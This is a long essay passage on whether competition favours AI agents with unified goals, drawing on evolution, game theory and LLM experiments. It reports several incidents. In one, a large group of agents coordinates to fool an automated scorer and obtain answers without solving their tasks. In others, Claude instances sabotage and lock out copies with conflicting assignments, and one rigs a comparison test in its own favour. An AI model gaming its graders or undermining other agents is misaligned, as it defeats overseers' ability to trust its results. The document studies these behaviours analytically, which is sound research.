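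Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete by the permitted route, so they shared an interest in finding a general way to fool the automated scorer. METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

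Some agents did give up their own chances to help the others. Learning about the scorer sometimes required an agent to end its run early or risk ruining its task, so organizers recruited agents that had little budget left. Another agent told one reluctant recruit that it had no score to lose and that its result would save hundreds. The recruit reasoned that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it apparently went ahead. A second recruit had a very large budget left but agreed after others pressed it, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

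That reasoning suggests a much weaker motive than a superorganism would require. Suppose an agent gives itself a 1% chance of passing and expects its experiment to raise the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each. The others gain 0.3 expected passes and the agent loses 0.01, so it would go ahead if it cared more than a thirtieth as much about another agent's pass as about its own. By contrast, an agent that still expected to pass had been the first to propose one kind of experiment, but called off its own version minutes before submitting. It put the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20% and thought the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases.

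The sacrifices were also based on a mistaken belief. The agents had quickly found a way to work out the answers without solving the tasks, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had done this. OpenAI ran no such check, so agents that thought they had nothing to lose could have passed.

METR noticed no agents that used the others' work without contributing, and many shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. This could reflect concern for the group. But one researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, and they may have taken each other's requests as instructions. Perrault and Wilder note that it is hard to tell from the public evidence whether the agents cared about each other or only shared goals. They propose testing this by giving an agent and its copy opposed interests. An agent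 that cares about the copy for the copy's sake should keep helping, while one that helped only because their goals matched should stop.

Whatever the motive, cooperation didn't help this lineage spread. OpenAI deactivated the research model after the incident.

### Copies with conflicting assignments

Anthropic ran an experiment close to that test, prompted by something it had seen in real use. It gave three instances of the same Claude model access to one system and asked each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The instances started with no information about each other's existence. Anthropic observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs for each model.

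With every model tested, instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. They shut down each other's programs, disguised their own, and locked each other out. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended in a win by force or never settled. In some runs, all but one of the instances gave up.

Newer models often made peace. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes one instance locked out the others before relenting. In several runs, the instances agreed to test which language performed best and let the winner keep the program. The instance working in Rust looked for test measures that would seem neutral but favor it. When it won, the others gave up their assignments.

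The instances had identical weights but no common aim, because each took its aim from its instructions. This isn't a clean test of loyalty to copies, since the instances may not have known that the others were copies. For example, an instance of Claude Mythos Preview worried that locking the others out might harm "real colleagues". Still, a firm that relied on the savings Wei Dai described could face the same problem whenever two managers gave their agents incompatible orders.

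A shared assignment can make cooperation much easier. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 instances of Claude that together wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, and the compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system.

### Unity in each copy or coordination among them

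Selection among groups of copies favors groups that act together, which doesn't require each member to have a single goal. Kesebir (2019), in *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms*, lists five properties of superorganisms: communication, unity of action, little heritable variation within the group, a common fate, and ways to settle conflicts in the group's favor. Exact copies start with little variation, and the other four properties depend on how people deploy the copies. A group can have all five even if each member has several values.

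Shulman likewise says the particular reason for self-sacrifice isn't essential. One emulation might accept deletion because it regards a similar copy's survival as its own, while another might accept it as a soldier accepts death for a country. Replacing workers with fresh copies would also preserve contextual values as well as it would preserve a single goal.

Copies of an agent can still come into conflict if their values depend on context. Suppose copies favor speed when they write code and caution when they review it, so that in 5% of tasks a writer and a reviewer keep undoing each other's changes and waste four hours. A fixed weighting of speed and caution would prevent this and save an average of 12 minutes per task. But if the copies follow a rule to stop and ask their owner when they conflict, and this takes ten minutes, the average time lost falls to 30 seconds per task. A fixed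 weighting could then save the group at most those 30 seconds, so selection for it would be weak.

Relentless agents can hurt their own group. When three copies have incompatible assignments, one can finish if the other two give way, but if all three persist, they may all fail. Competition between groups should therefore favor agents that drop their own task when continuing would hurt the rest of the group.

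The group itself could still be relentless. Shulman imagines a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. A superorganism could treat that loss like an ordinary round of deletions and rebuild in about ten weeks if its population doubled every three weeks. Nuclear deterrence would therefore be much weaker against a superorganism than against a government whose people fear for their lives.

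Superorganisms might also end the competition. Shulman suggests that rival groups could enforce a treaty through joint teams of inspectors, with copies from each side. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would stop them from taking secrets back to their own groups. If enough groups joined, they could act as a single world authority and limit further competition. The values that survived would depend on when this happened. Shulman therefore recommends choosing and testing the first emulations carefully, before selection has had long to change them.

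## Simple rules and several drives compared with constant optimisation

Even an agent with no copies, partners or rivals to deal with may do better if it doesn't maximize at every step. Working out the best action takes time and computing power, and the answer is only as good as the measure the agent uses. If these problems are serious enough, competition will favor agents that follow learned rules, have several drives or stop searching early.

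### The cost of calculating every choice

For example, an agent might handle billing requests for which a perfect answer is worth $1. If it works out every answer from scratch, it earns the full dollar but spends 20 cents on computing, which leaves 80 cents. It could instead apply a rule it learned in training, which costs almost nothing. With the rule, it earns 96 cents on each routine request and loses 24 cents on each of the others. Since 95% of requests are routine, it averages 90 cents. The agent does best if it applies the rule to routine requests and works out the rest from scratch, which brings in about 95 cents per request.

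Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains how training can produce such rules. In one example, a network searches a T-shaped maze for a reward that occasionally switches between the left and right arms. The ideal method would consider every possible sequence of future observations before each move, which quickly becomes too much to compute. A trained network might instead count its recent failures and switch arms after a certain number. Training does the calculation in advance, and the agent then reuses the result.

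Planning has the advantage when experience is scarce. Gwern cites PILCO, a method that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. PILCO can learn to balance a pole on a cart in as few as 10 attempts, while standard methods may struggle to do so in 10,000. But it needs so much computation that it can't handle problems much more complex than that.

Cheaper computing therefore makes planning more attractive. In the billing example, planning every answer becomes the best policy once it costs less than 4 cents per request. But developers can also use cheaper computing to train better rules, so the advantage of rules could shrink for years without disappearing. If the rule earned 99 cents on routine requests, for example, planning every answer would be the best policy only if it cost less than 1 cent per request.

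Limited computing power also affects an agent's methods more than its goals. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, pursues the single goal of winning by using a trained network to pick out promising moves and then searching ahead to check them. A coherent maximizer could likewise follow simple rules most of the time, so limited computing power is a weak argument against agents having unified goals or pursuing them relentlessly.

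### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Optimising hard for a measure creates a different problem. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one it has overestimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the broader observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target.

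Suppose a firm's agent chooses among business plans whose true profits average $100,000, with a standard deviation of $10,000. Its forecasts are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of $20,000. If it considers 100 plans and picks the one with the highest forecast, that forecast will be about $156,000. On average, only a fifth of the gap between that forecast and $100,000 reflects higher true profits, because the variance of true profits is a fifth of the variance of the forecasts. The chosen plan therefore earns about $111,000, which is $45,000 less than forecast but $11,000 more than the average for a plan chosen at random.

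Searching harder can do real damage if some plans exploit a flaw in the forecasts. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a forecast of $200,000 but actually loses $100,000:

| Plans considered | Best forecast without a flawed plan | Profit without a flawed plan | Chance of including a flawed plan | Average profit overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $134,000 | $107,000 | 1% | $105,000 |
| 100 | $156,000 | $111,000 | 10% | $91,000 |
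| 1,000 | $172,000 | $114,000 | 63% | −$21,000 |

An agent that stops after ten plans beats one that considers 1,000. If a second measure catches nine out of ten flawed plans, the average profit from considering 1,000 plans recovers to about $94,000. Gwern notes that companies similarly reward their staff on several measures to make them harder to game.

A good maximizer can correct for part of this. It would discount each forecast by its reliability, so it would prefer a forecast of $130,000 with a typical error of $5,000 (worth about $124,000 after discounting) to one of $150,000 with a typical error of $20,000 (worth about $110,000). It could also work out that a longer search isn't worth the risk. But it can do this only if it knows that flawed plans exist and roughly how common they are. An agent that doesn't know this may be safer with a fixed limit on its search.

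How much competition penalizes overoptimization depends on what determines survival. If a firm's survival depends on its actual profits, an agent that mistakes flawed plans for good ones will cost the firm money and be replaced. If investors reward forecasts instead, that agent will look like the best one until the losses arrive.

### Searching for variety

Direct pursuit of an objective can also fail when the route to the objective first leads away from it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this in 2011 by evolving controllers for simulated robots in a maze. The usual method kept the robots that finished closest to the exit. In the harder of two mazes, it favored robots that got stuck in dead ends near the exit, and it succeeded in only 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search, which kept robots that finished somewhere new regardless of their distance from the exit, succeeded in 39 of 40.

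The result depends on how much there is to explore. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of a maze, so robots could wander off indefinitely, novelty search lost its advantage. Real problems often allow an enormous number of new but useless behaviours.

A maximizer can also explore varied options as a means to its goal. A company that cares only about profit may pay for research with no obvious product because it expects some of the results to be valuable. An AI with one goal could give part of its computing budget to novelty search for the same reason. It would have to judge when apparent progress is misleading, which is hard, while an agent that is curious for its own sake doesn't have to make that judgment. Curiosity could therefore be more useful to a competitor that can't recognize misleading progress than to one that can.

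### Why animals have drives

Evolution is the longest-running test of what selection produces. Natural selection favours fitness, roughly the number of surviving descendants, but animals don't spend their lives calculating how to have more of them. They act on hunger, fear, curiosity and attachment to one another. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, whom Gwern quotes, described organisms in 1992 as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Natural selection can't respond to an individual animal's situation, so animals inherit responses that worked for their ancestors.

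Gwern generalizes this into a theory of two levels. The outer level selects on real results, such as death or bankruptcy, but it is slow and wasteful. A firm that learns only whether it went bankrupt gets one bit of information about millions of decisions. The inner level, such as a brain or a planning department, learns quickly from more frequent signals, though these can mislead it. The outer level removes lineages whose inner signals mislead them too much.

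DeepMind trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in the video game *Quake*. Each agent learned from internal rewards for events such as capturing flags. A slower process replaced agents that lost matches with altered copies of better ones, and the alterations included changes to the internal rewards. This process selected only for winning, but each surviving agent learned from rewards for several other things. This is direct evidence that competition on one measure can favor agents with several drives, although the drives all helped to win one game.

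Some drives also work as checks on planning. Gwern describes the physician Paul Brand's attempts to build gloves and socks that would warn people who couldn't feel pain, such as leprosy patients. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the team added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off before doing something dangerous and switched it back on afterwards. Gwern concludes that pain has to be hard to override because our plans are so often wrong, and suggests that mental fatigue similarly stops us from spending too long on one task.

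By the same logic, an AI agent with a spending limit it can't remove might outlast one that overrides its limit whenever its plan looks good. But Gwern's explanation depends on people planning poorly. An agent that plans much better would benefit less from such checks, and chronic pain shows that they can also do harm.

The outer level could act more strongly on AI than on companies. Gwern argues that companies haven't become steadily more efficient through selection because they can't copy themselves accurately, so a new division may have none of what made its parent successful. AI developers can copy their systems accurately, so selection could refine an agent's drives much further.

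### When an organism still counts as a maximizer

Biologists can treat an animal with many drives as a maximizer. The biologist Alan Grafen has worked out mathematical links between changes in gene frequencies and the choices of an agent that maximizes inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives as well as its own offspring. On this view, a bird that stops feeding when a hawk appears acts as if it had weighed food against danger, even though it has no concept of fitness.

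In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha accepts treating an organism as an agent with a goal only where it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to one overall goal. An animal with both hunger and fear can meet this condition, because both drives help it survive and reproduce. Some genes undermine this unity. In mice, a group of genes called the t haplotype is passed to about 90% of a male carrier's offspring instead of the usual half, although males with two copies are sterile or die. The group spreads even though it harms the mouse, so the mouse's genes don't all contribute to a single goal.

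AI agents could fail Okasha's test in a similar way, because their parts can spread separately. A prompt that gets agents to pass it on could become common even if it makes them worse at their jobs. If an agent's model, tools and instructions all succeed or fail together, selection is more likely to make them work toward one result. Even then, the agent could resemble the bird, with drives that promote growth on average but no plan to achieve it.

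The bird's drives also fail to serve its fitness when its surroundings change faster than selection can adjust those drives. People still like sugar in places where it is no longer scarce. Markets and technology change much faster than most habitats, so the "as if" description may often be a poor guide to what an AI agent will do next.

### Choices that look irrational

Animals' choices sometimes form a cycle, which should not happen if selection makes animals consistent. *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994) describes an experiment in which 15 bees chose between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they gave. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Such a cycle can arise if a bee compares depth and volume separately, as the purchasing agent did with price, speed and reliability. The other 12 bees' choices could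 be explained by a single ranking of the flowers.

Slime molds show a different inconsistency. In an experiment by Latty and Beekman, described in Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved slime molds chose their preferred food much more often when a third, worse food was also on offer. This shows that the available options affect their choices, but it isn't a preference cycle. The roundworm *C. elegans* does have cyclic preferences, which *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces to how different smells interact within single sensory neurons.

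Other animals choose more consistently. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants looking for a new home ignore irrelevant options in some situations. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) found that male flies ranked several genetic lines of females in one consistent order, and that choosing this way gave them more offspring. Selection therefore seems to produce consistent choices where they matter a lot, and to leave preference cycles in place elsewhere.

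Some apparent cycles are not mistakes. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) showed in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal gathering food at the highest possible rate can choose in a cycle. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* says this requires that what is available now indicates what will be available soon, and that the options take different amounts of time.

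The same thing can happen to an agent that takes one job at a time. Job A pays $60 for an hour, B pays $100 for two hours and C pays $130 for three. Jobs like B appear only in a busy market, where the agent can expect to earn $45 an hour from whatever comes next. In a slow market it can expect $20 an hour. To compare two jobs, it subtracts what its time is worth:

| On offer | Value of an hour | Pay minus the value of the time | Best choice |
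|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $45 | A: $15, B: $10 | A |
| B and C | $45 | B: $10, C: −$5 | B |
| A and C | $20 | A: $40, C: $70 | C |

The agent picks job A over B, B over C and C over A, yet it makes as much money as it can. It ranks the three jobs consistently within a slow market and within a busy one, and the cycle appears only when choices from both are combined. To run a money pump on the agent, a rival would have to make a slow market look busy.

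This agent and the animal in McNamara and colleagues' model are both maximizers. The finding is therefore evidence that maximizers can look inconsistent, but only weak evidence that selection favors agents without a single goal. So we also can't rule out that an AI has a coherent goal just because its choices seem circular.

Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, describe a decision process that is itself inconsistent. When random noise in the brain disturbs the comparison of options, a process that produces some cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) can make more accurate choices overall than one that produces none. An AI with less internal noise would benefit less from such a process.

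### Whether strong coherence is unnatural

*Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a post by DragonGod, draws a much broader conclusion from animals. Strong coherence means having unchangeable final goals, or choosing every action to maximize one fixed utility function. Fear, play and friendship helped mammals reproduce, but mammals came to value them for their own sake. DragonGod infers that selection and training produce minds that repeat what used to work, much as shard theory predicts, and suspects that strong coherence is "anti-natural" for intelligent systems. DragonGod calls this low-confidence speculation.

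One commenter replied that humans may be an early stage. Evolution had little time to adapt us to industrial life, and an imperfectly coherent species may be able to build a maximizer faster than it could become one. Another pointed out that an agent with many values could build a maximizer even if it would never turn itself into one, perhaps by putting an existing AI inside a loop that scores the AI's plans against a fixed goal.

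DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a capable maximizer, and that searching for good performers, as training does, doesn't produce one. This is reasonable for current methods but weak as a forecast, because both people and AI are looking for better methods. Animals are also a limited guide, because their brains run on little energy and natural selection couldn't plan ahead or rewrite them from scratch. But someone who builds a maximizer still has to make it outperform its rivals, and rules, noise and bad measures could all make that difficult.

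DragonGod asked for experiments on whether AI systems become more coherent as developers scale them up. Researchers have since run some, though they measured a narrower kind of coherence.

### The hot mess study

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory, which holds that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. According to *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, he thinks an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. If so, an agent with ten times its rival's total capability would have over three times the effective capability, even if it applied only 30% coherently and its rival applied 90%. Between two agents with equal total capability, the more coherent one would still be more effective.

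Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the theory by splitting the errors of AI models into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose two controllers are meant to keep a room at 20 degrees. One averages 23 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, so its squared error averages 3² + 1² = 10 and its error-incoherence is 10%. The other averages 21 degrees with a standard deviation of 3, so its error is also 10, but its error-incoherence is 90%.

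The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced that share in most cases.

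Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and somewhat higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

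In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with pursuing goals. A superhuman agent that made very few errors could score as highly incoherent if those errors were random, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. One of the researchers conceded that the term "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment.

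The effect of length is better supported, and Hägele and colleagues call it their most robust finding. But *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests the questions may cause this effect. A long chain of plausible reasoning can often justify more of the possible answers than a short one, whatever model produces it.

However, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that two wrong answers from a model to the same question were more likely to match when its reasoning mode was on. This was true in all ten comparisons across two Qwen3 models, with everything else about the models kept the same. On a set of hard science questions, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. The pattern held when Althoubi compared only the questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Shen and Yao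 (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, likewise found that wrong answers were more concentrated in larger models and in those built for reasoning.

These results don't directly contradict the hot mess study, because Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter. Reasoning could make a model's errors more alike in general, even if the errors still vary most in the attempts with the longest reasoning. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that had to keep choosing between waiting and eating. Among the agents that failed, those whose explanations contained the most reasoning contradicted themselves in 1.89% of cases, compared with 0.43% for those with the least, but the correlation was very weak.

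We can't use any of these measures to determine whether a model has one goal or several. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer about chemistry does not have a goal of being wrong. An agent that tried to steal from every customer but succeeded only half the time would have highly variable results, even though it pursued the same goal every time.

The measures are more useful for predicting which errors competition will remove. Averaging four readings from independent copies of the second room controller would cut its variance from 9 to 2.25 and its total error from 10 to 3.25. Doing the same with the first would cut its total error only to 9.25. Hägele and colleagues found that combining attempts reduced variance in language models in the same way, so a developer can sell a fairly reliable product built on an erratic model. Averaging doesn't work for an agent that sends payments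 or deletes files, because it can't average several irreversible actions. Buyers of such agents have a strong reason to prefer models that act correctly on a single attempt.

As models improve at this, a larger share of the remaining error may come from the goals developers trained into them. Hägele and colleagues warn that a mismatch between the training objective and what its designers intended could become the main source of error in more capable models.

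## Trust, commitment and retaliation among agents

A seller's agent offers to build a dataset for $50, paid in advance. The dataset is worth $80 to the buyer and costs $20 to produce, so each side gains $30 if the deal goes through. But once the seller has the money, it earns more by delivering nothing. Suppose no court can make it deliver and the two will never trade again. A buyer who knows that the seller always does whatever earns it the most at the moment will refuse to pay. The seller then earns nothing, while a rival known for keeping its word earns $30.

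Threats have the same problem. Suppose two agents can split $10,000 in savings, and the first makes the second a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the second always takes the better of its options, it will accept $1, so the first has no reason to offer more. But if the second is known to refuse anything below $4,000, the first will offer $4,000.

In one case that the economist Thomas Schelling analyzed in 1960, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but the victim can't make a believable promise not to go to the police. Schelling's solution was for the victim to confess to something shameful, which the kidnapper could reveal if the victim broke the promise. In 1987 the economist Robert Frank argued that a conscience can also make promises believable. People who would feel terrible about cheating won't cheat even when they would gain from it, and others who can recognize such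 people will want them as partners. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, argue that commitment can explain honesty and sincerity, as well as anger and vengefulness, even among strangers who meet only once.

So the reactions of others can favor side constraints, which make an agent less relentless. They can also favor an agent that retaliates even when doing so leaves it worse off, although two agents that both insist on $6,000 of the $10,000 will get nothing. Neither kind of agent has to be inconsistent. An honest agent, for example, may dislike cheating more than it likes $50.

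### How preferences evolve when others can see them

In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way to study which preferences survive. Individuals act on their own preferences, but only their material payoffs determine how common their type becomes. An agent can earn the most without trying to if its preferences change what others do.

For example, suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price is $12 minus their total output. If both maximize profit, each produces 4 units and earns $16. Now suppose one firm uses an agent that aims for volume rather than profit and will produce 6 units whatever happens. If the other firm knows this, it does best to cut back to 3 units. The price is then $3, so the firm with the agent earns $18 and its rival earns $9. Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed in 2007 that in almost every game, some departure from maximizing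 one's own payoff is an advantage if others can see it. The departure can be aggressive, as it is here, and if both firms used such agents, the price would fall to zero.

Whether selection favors trustworthy agents depends largely on whether others can see their preferences. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied different degrees of observability in 2007. If individuals can observe each other's preferences, only outcomes with the highest total payoff can be stable. If preferences are hidden and partners are matched at random, evolution tends to favor agents that simply maximize their own payoff, because others can't respond to preferences they can't see. Buyers, for example, would treat an honest seller like any other.

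The prisoner's dilemma shows why observability helps. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose everyone defects and earns 1. A few newcomers arrive who cooperate when they recognize their own kind and defect against everyone else. They earn 3 from each other and 1 from the rest, so they spread.

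Cheats can undo this by imitating the newcomers. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models the ability to deceive as evolving along with preferences. Under mild assumptions, an outcome with the highest total payoff is stable only if the gain from cheating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. This effective cost is the cost of being clever enough to deceive, divided by the chance that the deception works. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating a cooperator gains 5 − 3 = 2. If deception costs 1 per match and works 40% of the time, its effective cost is 2.5 and cooperation is stable. If it works 60% of the time, its effective cost is 1.67 and cooperation isn't stable. AI could therefore undermine trust if it lowers the cost of deception without making detection easier.

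### Meeting one's own kind

Cooperators can also do well without recognizing anyone, if they meet each other often enough. Suppose half the population always cooperates and half always defects. If agents meet their own type half the time and a random partner otherwise, 75% of a cooperator's partners cooperate, compared with 25% of a defector's. Cooperators then earn 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 on average, and defectors earn 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.0. If agents meet their own type only a fifth of the time and a random partner otherwise, the shares are 60% and 40%, and cooperators earn 1.8 against the defectors' 2.6.

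With these payoffs, cooperators take over if agents meet their own type at least half the time, and die out if agents do so a third of the time or less. In between, both types survive. The rate at which agents meet their own type plays the same role as relatedness in Hamilton's rule, but here the partners don't have to be copies.

In 2013, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull worked out which preferences evolution favors when agents tend to meet their own type. In their model, an agent with a degree of morality *k* gives weight 1 − *k* to its own payoff and weight *k* to the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way. An agent with *k* = 0 is purely selfish, while one with *k* = 1 does what it would want everyone to do. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) summarizes the result as evolution leading to a *k* equal to the extent to which agents meet their own type.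 If partners are random, *k* is 0. If agents meet their own type half the time, *k* is ½, which is just enough for an agent to cooperate with a cooperator, since cooperating is worth 3 to it and defecting is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3.

This kind of agent still has a single utility function with fixed weights, so the result is evidence against pure selfishness but not against unified goals.

### Retaliation and extortion

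When the same agents keep meeting, even a selfish one has a reason to cooperate, because its partner can retaliate. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. An agent that always cooperates gets 3 points per round, while one that defects gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round. Cooperating therefore scores at least as well on average if the chance of another round is always at least 50%.

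In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that seem to do better than this. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that these strategies depend only on the previous round, yet can fix a linear relationship between the two players' average scores. Mutual defection pays each player 1, and one extortion strategy ensures that the extortioner's gain over that payoff is three times its opponent's. Against an opponent that always cooperates, this extortioner averages 3.73 and the opponent 1.91. The opponent can't do better by changing its behavior, because anything that hurts the extortioner hurts it too.

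Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin showed in 2013 that extortion usually fails in evolving populations, except very small ones. An extortioner never scores less than its opponent, but when two extortioners meet, they can't each gain three times as much as the other, so both defect and earn 1 point per round. In a population of extortioners and unconditional cooperators, the extortioners outscore the cooperators only while they make up less than 44% of the population.

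Extortioners do even worse against tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. Over a long match, an extortioner and a tit-for-tat player both average 1 point per round, while two tit-for-tat players average 3. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads among extortioners even when few players use it. Stewart and Plotkin found that the strategies that last in large populations are generous. These strategies keep cooperating often enough to restore mutual cooperation, and accept a slightly lower score than their opponents.

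Extortion can still work against people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments in which volunteers played against computer programs. When the games were long and the volunteers knew they were facing a program, they learned to cooperate with extortionate programs even though the programs kept extorting them. The extortionate programs outscored generous ones, and more than half of them averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

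*Outlearning extortioners* identifies "unbending" strategies, which resist extortion so firmly that an extortioner trying to raise its own score ends up offering a fair split. An agent that always chose its best response would give in to the extortion.

### Tournaments between language models

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the payoffs used above. The main tournaments started with two copies each of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and ten classic strategies. In each of five phases, all 24 agents played each other, and the more successful types got more copies in the next phase. The language models' prompt included the probability that a match would end after each round and an instruction to maximize their total score.

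| Chance of ending each round | Gemini's cooperation rate | Gemini's final copies | GPT-4o-mini's cooperation rate | GPT-4o-mini's final copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 2 | 87.6% | 3 |
| 25% | 76.8% | 2 | 87.1% | 2 |
| 75% | 2.2% | 16 | 95.7% | 0 |

When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, there usually isn't another round in which to retaliate, so defection is the better strategy. Gemini adjusted and grew to two-thirds of the population. The only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting. GPT-4o-mini became even more cooperative, never defected first, and was extinct by the third phase.

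When the chance of ending was 10%, the most successful program estimated which of several strategies its opponent was using and chose the best response. It went from two copies to seven. In a separate tournament with the same chance of ending, three language models faced this program and one that moved at random. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time. Gemini and the estimating program each took six of the 20 places, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku took five, and GPT-4o-mini took three. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model, returning to cooperation 63% of the time after a partner had exploited it, compared with 9% for Gemini.

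The most successful strategy overall was therefore to cooperate when the other side could retaliate and to be ruthless when it couldn't. This doesn't show that selection favors several values, because one instruction to maximize points is enough to explain Gemini's behavior. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies may be luck, but the result at 75% is too large to be luck.

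Diplomacy is a harder test, because the players talk. In this board game, seven European powers negotiate in private and then all move at once, so any promise can turn out to be a lie. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 41.2 points, and stayed on good terms with the other powers even as its army grew. Kimi-K2 came second with 40.6. It broke 51% of its promises, the highest rate among the four models whose promises the researchers tracked. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate, 35%, and scored 39.5. The margins of error are around three points, so the scores don't clearly favor either keeping promises or breaking them.

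When the researchers removed negotiation from the game, o3's winning margin over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 to 3.1 points. They suggest that strong relationships had made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies.

Some broken promises were probably mistakes. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another power's units, and language models often get support orders wrong. Attacking more often had a much clearer benefit than lying. Devstral-Small had been leaving many of its units idle, and when the researchers rewrote its prompt to tell it to attack constantly, it won nine games out of ten instead of three.

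In *Age of LLM*, models already at war accepted only 1 of 14 peace offers, 3 of 46 ceasefires and 3 of 59 ultimatums. The scoring partly explains this. Peace gave each side one point and victory gave three, so a model that put its chance of winning above one in three would expect to score more by continuing to fight.

### Simulated societies

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) created communities of 25 GPT-4o agents and used prompts to strengthen or remove one value at a time. The agents worked in three shared factories, used up resources each day to stay alive, and could give each other resources or attack each other.

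Communities without benevolence soon collapsed. When the researchers removed benevolence from only some of the agents, the population dropped abruptly once about a quarter of them lacked it. Emphasizing power led to more betrayal and deception. It raised output per agent but kept the population down. Cooperation didn't always help a community grow, since emphasizing tradition made agents more cooperative but slightly reduced the population.

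Benevolent communities therefore did best, but that doesn't show which agents would do best within a community. A few traitors among benevolent neighbors might outlive them all, even if a community of traitors would starve.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more freedom. It ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents and laws against theft, violence and arson but no enforcement. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. IFLScience quotes the team's crime totals.

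| Model running the town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

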